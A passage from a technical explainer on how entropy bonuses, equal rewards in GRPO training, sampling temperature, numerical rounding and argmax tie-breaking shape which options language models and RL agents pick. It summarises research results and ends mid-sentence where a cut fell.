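A language model is also a policy, but it has far more actions to choose from than any robot in the earlier examples. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Adding that token to the text produces the next state. The episode ends when the model chooses a special end token or reaches a length limit. Qwen2.5-7B, a downloadable model from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln 152,064 ≈ 11.9 nats per token. A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with the natural logarithm.

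A model that chose uniformly from this vocabulary would write gibberish. Only one token in 152,064 ends the response, so with a limit of 8,192 tokens, about 95% of its responses would run to the limit. Trained models are close to the opposite extreme. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* that Qwen2.5-7B gives a probability above one in a million to fewer than five tokens on average.

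### How equal rewards cancel out

When researchers train a model to solve mathematics problems, they usually reward whole responses. A program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO needs no critic because it compares responses with each other. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, for example 16. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response gets this value as its advantage. The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, with the same clipping as in PPO.

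If one response in a group of four is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero, and so is the standard deviation. GRPO then sets the advantages to zero by convention instead of dividing zero by zero.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, prove that the reward part of the objective is then zero whatever the network's weights are, so its gradient is also zero. They add that a penalty for departing from a reference policy, if the designer uses one, still applies. So does an entropy bonus, because neither term contains the advantages.

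This cancellation is more reliable than the one in PPO because the average of identical rewards always equals each reward exactly, while a critic's errors can make advantages nonzero when they should be zero. Without a baseline, the rewards don't cancel. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes that plain REINFORCE uses the raw reward even when all the responses in a group agree. It can therefore drift in the way described earlier.

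The rewards have to be exactly equal. If a grader gives one response 0.501 and the other three 0.500, dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages, 1.73 and −0.58, as one right answer and three wrong ones.

Rewards can also be uninformative without being constant. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a reward set to 1 or 0 by coin toss, regardless of the response. In a group of 16 responses, the chance that all the rewards match is 1 in 32,768, so nearly every group has nonzero advantages. They showed that clipping lowers entropy, making the model more predictable, even though the advantages average out to zero and a simple calculation that ignores clipping predicts no change in entropy. Clipping has no such effect with a constant reward, because it can't change an advantage of zero.

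Groups with equal rewards occur often in ordinary training, because a model may get an easy problem right every time and a hard one wrong every time. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and generates new ones. In experiments by Hu, Jia and colleagues, DAPO generated about three batches of responses for each batch it used. They trained their own models with no reference penalty and no entropy bonus, so under standard GRPO an equal-reward group contributed nothing to the update.

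### Random tokens or the reference model

When every response earns the same reward, only the entropy bonus is left to shape the policy. The usual entropy bonus is a one-step bonus, averaged over the tokens of the sampled responses, so it leads to the uniform policy over all 152,064 tokens. A path-entropy bonus would make the model even less likely to stop, because choosing the end token rules out all later choices.

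If only the reference penalty is left, the model returns to the reference policy, as the formula in the previous section shows. The reference is usually the model as it was before this training began, and a model that starts there does not change.

When both terms are present, the model maximizes αH(π) − βKL(π‖π_ref) at each token, where β is the weight of the reference penalty. The method used for the entropy bonus gives

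π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(β/(α + β)).

This is the reference policy sampled at temperature T = 1 + α/β. The balance therefore depends on the ratio of the two weights, and their overall size affects only how fast the model reaches it.

With such a large vocabulary, even a moderate ratio of α to β can be harmful. For example, the reference model might give one sensible token a probability of 0.9, a second sensible token almost 0.1, and each of the remaining 152,062 tokens one in ten billion. Those remaining tokens have a combined probability of 0.0015%. Their share rises to 0.01% if α is a tenth of β, to 2.8% if α is half of β, and to 55% if the two weights are equal.

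These figures assume the exact KL penalty. GRPO implementations commonly estimate the penalty from the sampled tokens, using a formula whose average gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. This version is weaker at suppressing tokens to which the reference policy gives almost no probability. In the same example, with α at a tenth of β, those tokens end up with about 22% of the probability instead of 0.01%.

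The choice of reference also matters. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that designers can measure the penalty from a fixed model, as the original GRPO did, or from the recent version of the policy that wrote the responses. A penalty measured from the recent policy limits the size of each update but doesn't pull the model back to where it started. Under constant reward, the entropy bonus would then flatten the policy a little more with each update. If every update reached its optimum with α at a tenth of β, ten updates would flatten the policy as much as multiplying the temperature by 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6, and further updates would continue to flatten it.

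### How hard the bonus pulls

Suppose one token is better than all the others by an amount Δ, and the others are equally bad. With a one-step bonus, the best policy gives the good token half the probability when

Δ = α ln 152,063 ≈ 11.9α.

The required Δ is about 0.6 for α = 0.05, 0.12 for α = 0.01 and 0.012 for α = 0.001. With only two options, any positive Δ gives the better one more than half the probability. A language model needs a much larger reward difference to favor the best token this strongly at the same entropy weight, and one stray token in a long response may not lower the chance of a right answer by that much.

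A given amount of probability also adds the most entropy when it is spread over unlikely tokens. If a model gives one token all the probability and then moves 1% to a single alternative, its entropy rises from 0 to 0.056. If it spreads that 1% over the rest of the vocabulary, the entropy rises to 0.175, about three times as much.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues describe this pull using the factor 1 + ln π(a), which the entropy term contributes to the gradient for each token. At least 142,064 tokens in the vocabulary must have a probability below one in 10,000, and for each of them the factor has an absolute value of at least 8.2. The researchers add that the factor occurs at every position in a response, so the total pressure grows with length.

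They acknowledge that this measures the pressure on probabilities, not the change in the network. Rare actions recover slowly under softmax, so the probability of a one-in-ten-billion token barely changes at first. The bonus's pull on unlikely tokens grows as they gain probability. A network can also bring many logits closer together at once, because it computes all of them from the same internal numbers.

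In a GRPO run by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.05 drove the policy to a uniform distribution. They also tested which tokens were responsible, using a different 7-billion-parameter model and the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. The model scored 57.9% without a bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the full vocabulary, and 58.1% when the bonus covered only the likely tokens. These scores fit their explanation, but one problem is worth 3.3 points on this test, and they did not repeat the training runs.

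*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained with PPO on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. With responses of up to 512 tokens and no bonus, the model solved 64.1% of the test problems. An entropy weight of 0.01 lowered this by 64.1 points, to almost zero. With a limit of 32 tokens, the same weight lowered accuracy by 30.0 points.

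They explain the role of length with a formula. If the bonus moves probability ε to invalid tokens at each step, and a single invalid token ruins the response, then a response of T tokens stays valid with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ.

| Probability of an invalid token (ε) | 32 tokens | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 95% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 60% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 72% | 0.6% | practically 0 |

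The formula overstates the risk if a model can recover from a stray token, and it treats every position as equally risky. But it fits another of their findings. On competition mathematics, the smaller weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved results when responses were limited to 512 tokens. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every weight they tried made results worse.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Shen gives an upper limit on how much reward a trained model can lose, and the part of this limit that comes from the entropy bonus is

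α(L ln|A| − ln N),

where L is the maximum length, |A| the vocabulary size and N the number of best possible responses. With α = 0.01, L = 512, 152,064 tokens and a single best response, this comes to about 61. If the reward for a response is at most 1, such a limit guarantees nothing. More good responses lower it. In a simulated problem with 100,000 actions, Shen found that an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only one or five were.

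All these runs had informative rewards, which pulled the models away from random text. The runs show how strong the bonus is against that pull, but they don't show how a model behaves under constant reward. When the reward is constant, only a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model opposes the bonus. Without that penalty, even a very small bonus weight should eventually lead the model to produce random tokens.

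### Training with no useful reward

The most direct evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). Its main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and tested it on 500 others. Some other runs removed the reward part of the GRPO loss, which has the same effect as giving every response the same reward. Another run kept the full loss but replaced the training problem's answer with a wrong number that the model could never guess, so its responses earned zero. The entropy bonus, where used, had a weight of 0.001.

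| What was left to move the model | Best test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.8% |
| Reference penalty and weight decay | 39.0% |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4% |
| Entropy bonus, reference penalty and weight decay | 65.4% |
| The same three terms, plus a reward the model never earned | 64.4% |

Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at each update, made little difference here. The last two scores are close, as expected from the proof in *ExTra*, since a reward that is always zero had about the same effect as no reward term. Without an entropy bonus, the model's score hardly changed.

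The entropy bonus raised the score by a surprising amount. These are the best scores at any point in training, and the peak with the bonus alone came after only 20 steps. Two other models also improved, by 6 to 7 points, but only in the first several steps. The early gain may have come from added randomness making the model repeat its usual mistakes less often. One of the untrained model's sample responses, for example, repeated a single word and never gave an answer. A rise in test scores doesn't show that the reward taught the model anything.

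Prakash and Buvanesh (*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, 2025) studied a task that their model could not solve at all. Each problem listed the links of a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and the model had to give the path from the centre to the end of one branch. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five responses per problem, a sampling temperature of 0.6 and a reference penalty of weight 0.001. Their settings include no entropy bonus. Their basic algorithm was Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

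The model earned no reward in training, and its success rate was still zero at the end. Prakash and Buvanesh attribute this to zero gradients, which leave the model unchanged. The reference penalty made no difference because the model already matched the reference. When they added networks with five branches of five nodes to the training data, which the model could sometimes solve, it learned the harder task too, using the same algorithm.

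They also tried three methods meant to help when rewards are rare, and all three failed. One of them, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, still changed the model's behaviour. It lowers the probability of each failed response using a separate weight, rather than comparing the response with the group's average. With N = 8, the setting they used, this weight approaches 7 before any clipping as failure becomes certain. With a reference penalty of 0.001, the model's responses grew longer and degenerated into repeated characters. A stronger penalty, starting at 0.1, prevented this but didn't help the model solve the task. A model that receives no reward can therefore stay as it was or get stuck in repetition, depending on the rest of the algorithm.

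### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

Several researchers keep the entropy bonus but apply it only to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Huang and colleagues select a set of tokens at each step, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 and reward the entropy of the resulting distribution. The set is either the two most likely tokens or, in another version, the smallest set with a total probability of at least 99%. This approach did better than both plain PPO and the ordinary bonus in their tests on mathematics, Countdown and a task based on human preferences.

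Under constant reward, such a bonus makes the model choose randomly among plausible continuations instead of producing random text. Suppose the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09, and the rest share 0.01. The two-token version moves the top two logits towards each other until each token has a probability of about 0.45, while the tokens outside the top three still share only about 0.01.

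The two versions differ when the model is nearly certain. After "2 + 2 =", a model might give "4" a probability of 99.99%. The two-token version would slowly shift probability from "4" to the runner-up, say "5", until the model chose each equally often. The 99% version would do nothing, because its set would contain only "4", and a single option has no entropy.

But the 99% set can grow. In the example with three likely tokens, evening out their probabilities raises the combined probability of all the other tokens from 1.0% to 1.3%. The three then total less than 99%, so a fourth token joins the set. How much the set grows depends on how quickly the probabilities fall off.

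Shen selects a fixed percentage of the vocabulary instead. Even 1% would be about 1,520 tokens, far more than the handful to which Qwen2.5-7B usually assigns much probability, so under constant reward many of the choices would still be poor. Shen's method also lowers the entropy weight, down to a minimum, when the entropy of the selected tokens exceeds an upper limit. With constant reward, nothing brings the entropy back down, so it would stay near the limit if the minimum weight is zero and keep rising slowly if it is not.

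Hu, Zhang and colleagues reward variety between responses instead of between tokens. They add a random number from 1 to 10 to half of the prompts. The objective rewards entropy at half strength on the plain prompts and penalizes it on the numbered ones, so that each number leads to its own confident line of reasoning. This raised the score on the 30-problem test to 62.1%. With constant reward, the same objective would push the model towards random text on plain prompts and a single fixed response to each numbered prompt. The same network has to produce both, so the actual result would be some compromise.

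## How sampling temperature turns near-ties into random picks

Once training has fixed a model's logits, the sampling temperature T determines how often the model picks each option. The denominator in softmax is the same for every option, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. For options a and b this leaves

p(a)/p(b) = exp((z(a) − z(b))/T).

Suppose the robot's network gives the left door a logit 0.1 higher than the right door's. At T = 1, the odds of going left are exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105 to 1, so the robot goes left 52.5% of the time and right 47.5%. At T = 0.1, the odds are exp(1) ≈ 2.7 to 1, and it goes left 73% of the time. At T = 0.01, they are exp(10), about 22,000 to 1, and it goes right only 0.005% of the time. The table shows how often the robot goes left for this gap and others.

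| Gap between the logits | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73% | 99.995% |
| 1 | 73% | 99.995% | practically 100% |

The numbers repeat along the diagonals because only the ratio of the gap to the temperature matters. An exact tie stays even at every temperature above zero. If the gap is less than 0.4T, the robot picks the leading option at most 60% of the time. If it is more than 4.6T, the robot picks that option at least 99% of the time. With a gap of 0.1, for example, it picks the leading option just over half the time at T = 1 and almost always at T = 0.01.

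Gaps of this size can easily arise under constant reward, for example when a soft actor-critic agent divides small value errors by α.

The formula also implies that changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds of one option over another to the power 1/T. If the odds of a language model picking one word over another are 55 to 45 at T = 1, they become 88 to 12 at T = 0.1 and 52.5 to 47.5 at T = 2.

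### Many options and cut-offs

When there are many options, one can be far more likely than any other and still be picked less often than the rest combined. Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 152,064 has a logit 10 higher than all the others, which are tied. At T = 1 it is about 22,000 times as likely as any other token, but sampling picks it only 13% of the time. Its share rises to 91% at T = 0.7 and 99.97% at T = 0.5. Real models don't spread the remaining probability so evenly, but thousands of unlikely tokens can still have a substantial combined probability.

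Many systems therefore remove unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Google says its models apply top-k first, then top-p, and then use temperature sampling to pick the final token from those left. In that order, changing the temperature cannot bring back a removed token.

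A cut-off can turn a near-tie into a certainty. If the robot's left-hand door has a probability of 52.5% and the right-hand door 47.5%, top-p sampling with p = 0.5 always picks the left, because that door reaches the threshold alone. Cut-offs can also break exact ties, which temperature never does. With 30 equally likely options and p = 0.95, the first 29 reach the threshold and the thirtieth never appears. With top-k sampling and k = 10, twenty of them never appear. The software drops whichever tied options it sorts last.

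### Equal outcomes with unequal tokens

Temperature acts on tokens, but people usually care about outcomes, and a model can often express the same outcome in several ways. Suppose someone asks a language model to suggest a city for a weekend trip. Its reply starts with "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 25% of the time, and "The" 25% of the time, and "The" is always followed by "Italian capital". At T = 1 the two cities are equally likely. At T = 0.1 the model suggests Paris 99.8% of the time, because "Paris" is the most likely first token. At T = 2 it suggests Rome 59% of the time, because two of the three first tokens lead to Rome. Two outcomes can therefore be tied at only one temperature.

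Models also commonly assign unequal probabilities to the labels of two plans when there is no reason to prefer either. If the logit for "A" is 1 higher than the logit for "B", the model picks plan A 73% of the time at T = 1, whatever the plans contain. Training with equal rewards may not remove this gap. The pick is then random but biased by the model's earlier training and the wording of the question.

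### Asking models to flip coins

Researchers have measured this bias by asking models to choose at random. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, a 2025 paper, asked for a coin flip in 50 different wordings and found that every language model it tested favoured heads. Larger models in the same family did about as badly as smaller ones. When the prompt described a coin with a different bias, models trained to follow instructions matched it slightly better, but they still favoured heads.

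Models can recognize a fair coin, but they have trouble simulating one. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B sets of 100 coin flips generated by ordinary software and asked whether each set came from a coin with a given bias. The model was good at rejecting sets that didn't match. When it had to produce the flips itself, the results often didn't match the bias it had been told to use.

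They then tested four models at their default settings. They asked each model to output 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise, making 100 separate requests for each of 101 probabilities from 0 to 1. Averaged over four ways of wording the request, every model missed the stated probability by about 20 percentage points. A perfect random generator would have missed by about 3 points because 100 draws are a small sample.

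The prompt's wording made a large difference. Llama missed by 25 points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and by 12 when it gave the probabilities of both results, with 1 first. But the best wording varied by model. Asking for more reasoning before the answer helped Llama slightly but did not consistently help GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen-2.5.

Xiao and colleagues got better results with verbalized rejection sampling, which gives the model a candidate result from a fair coin and asks whether to accept it. If the target is a 70% chance of a 1, the model should accept every 1 and accept a 0 with probability 3/7, and the software tries again after each rejection. The method reduced Llama's average error from 20 points to 6.

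For a choice between two equal options, the correct rule is to accept every candidate, so all the randomness comes from the candidates rather than the model. If the model wrongly rejects some, the result is still fair as long as it rejects both options equally often. Xiao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models did better by writing and running a short program to draw the result.

A simpler way to guard against biased labels is to assign the options to the labels at random before each request. A model that picks "A" 73% of the time then picks each plan half the time. This doesn't help if the model is also biased toward something in the plans themselves.

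### Newer models and more than two options

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 and 2026 on 200 tasks, half of them with images. The tasks included coin flips and choices between synonymous instructions or grid positions. They prompted the models to choose at random and give only the answer, without reasoning. Each model did each task 50 times at T = 1, which leaves the model's computed probabilities unchanged.

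Each model's score is the entropy of its choices divided by the maximum possible entropy. A model that always picks the same option scores 0, and one that picks evenly scores close to 1. For two options, a split of 84 to 16 scores 0.63. The table gives the results for prompts in English.

| Model | Share of the more common side in coin flips | Score on text tasks | Score on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
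| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT 5.1 | 84% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The models no longer all favoured heads. GPT 5.1 and Gemini did, but Claude always answered tails, and Grok, Kimi and Qwen answered tails about two thirds of the time. Those last three results are weak evidence of bias, since a fair coin splits about 2 to 1 in a few percent of 50-flip runs. The results also varied by language. GPT 5.1 was close to even in Chinese but heavily skewed in French and Spanish, while Gemini was exactly even in Spanish but gave the same side every time in Chinese.

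A higher temperature is a poor remedy, as the odds formula shows. If GPT 5.1's answer depends on a single token, a split of 84 to 16 at T = 1 means a logit gap of about 1.66. At T = 2 the split would still be 70 to 30, and reaching 55 to 45 would take a temperature of about 8. At that temperature, other tokens would have most of the probability, so the model would rarely answer heads or tails.

When Zheng and colleagues asked models for a whole number from −10 to 10, Claude always gave the same one. Most of the other models favoured 3, 7 and their negatives. Replacing the labels A to D with shapes, Greek letters or random tags produced different preferences, which were often stronger.

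In another task, the models had to pick one of four pictures of a rose. The pictures were identical except that one had a blur at its edge, too faint for people to notice casually. Claude picked the blurred rose in 44 of 50 English trials, and Kimi usually picked the one next to it. A difference that doesn't affect the outcome can therefore decide a choice that its designer thinks is a tie.

Zheng and colleagues also report that models with higher user ratings tended to choose less randomly, and they suggest that training models to follow instructions is the reason. The comparison can't establish this, because it covers only seven models and they differ in many other ways. The results also don't show how the same models choose when they are free to reason or run code, which is how people often use them.

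### One token can decide the rest

The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already sampled, so an early random pick can determine much of what follows. Suppose a language model controls the robot and starts by writing a plan. At the word where the plan names a door, "left" and "right" have equal probabilities. Once the model has written "left", sending the robot right would contradict the plan, so the logit gap between the two words may be large at later mentions of the door.

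Following a plan written at the start makes the robot's behaviour consistent within a run but random between runs. With such a plan, the robot would go left on all ten visits to the hall in half of the runs, compared with only 1 run in 1,024 if it picked a door at random on each visit. Someone who watched only one run could easily mistake a random pick for a firm preference.

Long responses differ between runs even without close ties. Suppose that at every position one token has a probability of 99% and a single alternative has 1%. Two runs then pick the same token at a given position with probability 0.99² + 0.01² ≈ 98%, and they agree on all 500 tokens of a response only about once in 22,000 attempts. Most of these differences in wording won't change what the model does. They matter at branching points, where the alternatives lead to different actions.

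Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an example of branching. The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large downloadable model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and generated 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". By the end there were 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The 8 "New York City" responses can account for at most 8 of the 80, so most of the branching happened later.

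The company had set the temperature to zero for all 1,000 responses.

### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the randomness

At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same text as long as the logits are the same every time.

Logits that should be equal often aren't, because computers round. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and rounding gives 10²⁰ again, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the total. A language model computes each logit from many additions, and the order can vary because processors split long sums into pieces whose number and size can vary.

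The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, stores only 7 binary digits after the leading one. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Logits of 20.08 and 20.18 both round to 20.125, so a gap of 0.1 becomes an exact tie. FP16, another 16-bit format, has steps of about 0.016 in this range, and the 32-bit format FP32 has steps of about 0.000002.

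*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where rounding changed a model's answer. In one run, the two likeliest next words were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another run with the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The first pair has a logit gap of 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, and the second has almost no gap, so a single rounding step was apparently enough to change the top word.

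To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and settings: two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The largest differences came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature zero | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
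|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 (500 problems) | 1.0 points | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Average standard deviation of response length, AIME 2024 | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |

The 9.2-point difference is large partly because AIME 2024 has so few problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so the difference amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, rounding often changed the text but barely changed the accuracy. More than 90% of the BF16 responses diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The two models without long reasoning varied less, by about 2 points on AIME 2024. Yuan and colleagues found that the two leading tokens were often close in probability in the reasoning models, and a longer response also gives rounding more chances to change which token is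 picked.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which a model's accuracy changed by more than 10% between repeated runs of the same test at temperature zero.

### Other people's requests as a tie-breaker

Yuan and colleagues blame rounding combined with parallel processing, in which the order of additions can depend on how the processor schedules its work. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical. The order of additions changes with the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, because the software splits sums differently for small and large batches. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

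The outcome of a near-tie in a hosted model can therefore depend on other users' traffic. This looks random to the user, although the server would give the same results again if it received the same requests in the same batches. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues fit this account, since they varied the batch size as well as the hardware. Fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem, because the random number generator repeats itself but the logits can still change. Google promises only a best effort at identical responses when a user sets a seed.

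Sampling at a higher temperature makes the model less sensitive to rounding. At T = 1, an error of 0.125 changes an even split to 53 to 47. At temperature zero, the same error can change the probability of an option from 0 to 100%. Yuan and colleagues sampled at T = 0.7 and averaged the accuracy over 64 runs. For the model in the table, these averages varied across settings by only 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 points in FP32. The higher precision of FP32 didn't reduce the variation, which suggests that most of it came from the sampling itself.

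### Making near-ties repeatable

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who tests a model with a single run at temperature zero. FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16, so they also propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time for each calculation. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged when they used it.

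Thinking Machines Lab instead keeps the lower precision and makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 responses about Feynman were then identical. The method is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short responses in a test with a smaller model. It also still gives different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extends it with a system called ReproFuse, which uses only arithmetic operations that a common standard defines exactly, so that results also match across GPU types.

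These fixes make a pick repeatable, but it is still arbitrary. If two options tie except for rounding, the repaired system picks the same one in every run, for a reason unrelated to either option.

Joshi and colleagues object to making identical output the goal. In their example, a model completing a recipe gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Someone who sees "eggs" in every run cannot tell that "butter" was almost as likely. They argue that tests based on single fixed responses also miss rare but dangerous outputs, and that developers should aim for stable probabilities instead. Their argument is strong against always using temperature zero, but weaker against fixes that make logits repeatable. A system with those fixes can still sample at T = 1 with a new seed each time, and its probabilities are more stable than before.

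### Which models still accept a temperature

Until recently, most developers could choose the temperature with each request, but by late 2026 several providers had removed this control from their newer models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings unless they have turned the model's reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The restriction started earlier, as an error message quoted in a forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, shows a GPT-5 model rejecting a temperature of 0.1 and accepting only the default of 1.

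Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can fail if they set a temperature, top-k or top-p. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts these settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists them as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. According to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the model ignores all three, and developers should adjust its level of thinking instead. Users can't change the temperature of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, and its top-p is fixed at 0.95. Older Kimi models have adjustable temperatures, with defaults of 0, 0.6 or 1.

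Users of these newer models can't lower the temperature to make near-ties more consistent, or raise it to make a skewed choice more even. If they want a fair pick between equal options, they can supply a random number or have the model run code that draws one. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can still set any temperature.

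## Agents that always take the top score: tie-breaking and initialization

Softmax gives options with exactly equal scores the same probability at every temperature above zero. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the option with the highest score instead, an operation known as argmax. An argmax agent therefore needs an extra rule to choose between options tied for the highest score.

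As its temperature approaches zero, a softmax policy turns into argmax, with zero entropy, if one score is higher than all the others. If k options tie for the top score, the limit divides the probability equally among them and the entropy approaches ln k. Researchers often describe argmax as the limit of softmax, and *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2021) states that the entropy in this limit is zero, which is true only when there is a single top score.

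### Lowering the entropy weight to zero

The policy also has a limit as the entropy weight α goes to zero, but this limit is harder to predict. When several policies earn the same reward, any positive α still singles out one of them. Jhaveri and colleagues proved that in tasks with finitely many states and actions, as α shrinks to zero, the agent's policy converges to the optimal policy with the smallest total penalty for departing from the reference policy. This total includes penalties in later states, so the agent may favour one of two equally rewarded actions because of what follows it.

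They demonstrated this on a task with three states and two actions, using a uniform reference policy and γ = 0.9. In one state, both actions were optimal. As they lowered α, the agent came to take the first action there every time. They then tried their alternative, which learns the values with a much smaller weight than it uses for acting. In the notation used here, it learns with α = T² and draws actions by softmax at temperature T. As T approached zero, the agent took the two actions equally often. The two methods gave the same policy in the other two states.

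The earlier example of two equally good rooms, one of which requires more precision, shows a similar split, which becomes extreme if the robot stays in its chosen room forever. Suppose both buttons in the left-hand room pay 1, but only one of the two in the right-hand room does. In the right-hand room the robot must press the same button every time, for a penalty of α ln 2 per step. With γ = 0.9, the penalties total 9α ln 2. The policy divides this total by α, so the odds of going left approach 2⁹ = 512 to 1 as α shrinks. With separate settings, the odds are only 2^(9T) to 1, so the robot goes left about 65% of the time at T = 0.1 and 52% at T = 0.01.

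With separate settings, a designer can discourage an action without forbidding it by giving it a low reference probability. The agent then takes the action only where it is optimal, and rarely if another action is just as good. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that the ordinary limit does not guarantee this, because an agent may take the discouraged action very often if it can follow the reference policy freely afterwards.

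The ordinary limit can also depend on rounding. In another of their tasks, one action led to a certain return of 2 and the other to a return of 4 or 0 with equal probability. Both actions average 2, so an agent that maximizes average return has no preference between them. When they lowered the weight to one billionth, the ordinary method produced different distributions of returns in 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Separate settings made the result more stable, though rounding could still affect it.

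With zero reward and entropy relative to a uniform reference, every action has the same value, so both methods give the uniform policy. With absolute entropy, the methods differ. The best policy at zero reward doesn't depend on α, so the robot in the hall still goes right to the workshop 78% of the time when α is lowered. With separate settings, the workshop's advantage of 1.25α becomes 1.25T², which softmax divides by T to give 1.25T. The robot then goes right 53% of the time at T = 0.1 and 50.3% at T = 0.01.

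### What the software does with an exact tie

A program that looks for the highest score usually goes through the options in order and stores the best so far. If it replaces the stored option only when it finds a strictly higher score, it returns the first of the tied options. If it also replaces the stored option when the scores are equal, it returns the last. A designer can instead have the program collect all the tied options and pick one at random.

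According to their documentation, the *argmax* functions in NumPy, a library for numerical computing, and PyTorch, a library for neural networks, both return the first of any tied options. But in a forum thread, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch 1.6.0 reports that four tied zeros gave the last position, and a reply says that version 1.7 fixed this. An agent with four tied actions could therefore have switched from the last action to the first because of a software update.

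Other functions have weaker guarantees about ties. In MindSpore, another neural-network library, argmax may not return the first tied option on Ascend chips. In the thread *Whether `cummax.indices` returns first, last etc. occurence*, a PyTorch user found that a function for running maximums always returned the last tied position, although the documentation did not specify which one. The user added a test to detect any future change.

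These rules have their clearest effect in Q-learning, a common method that stores an action value for each action in each state. After each step, it updates the value of the action it took:

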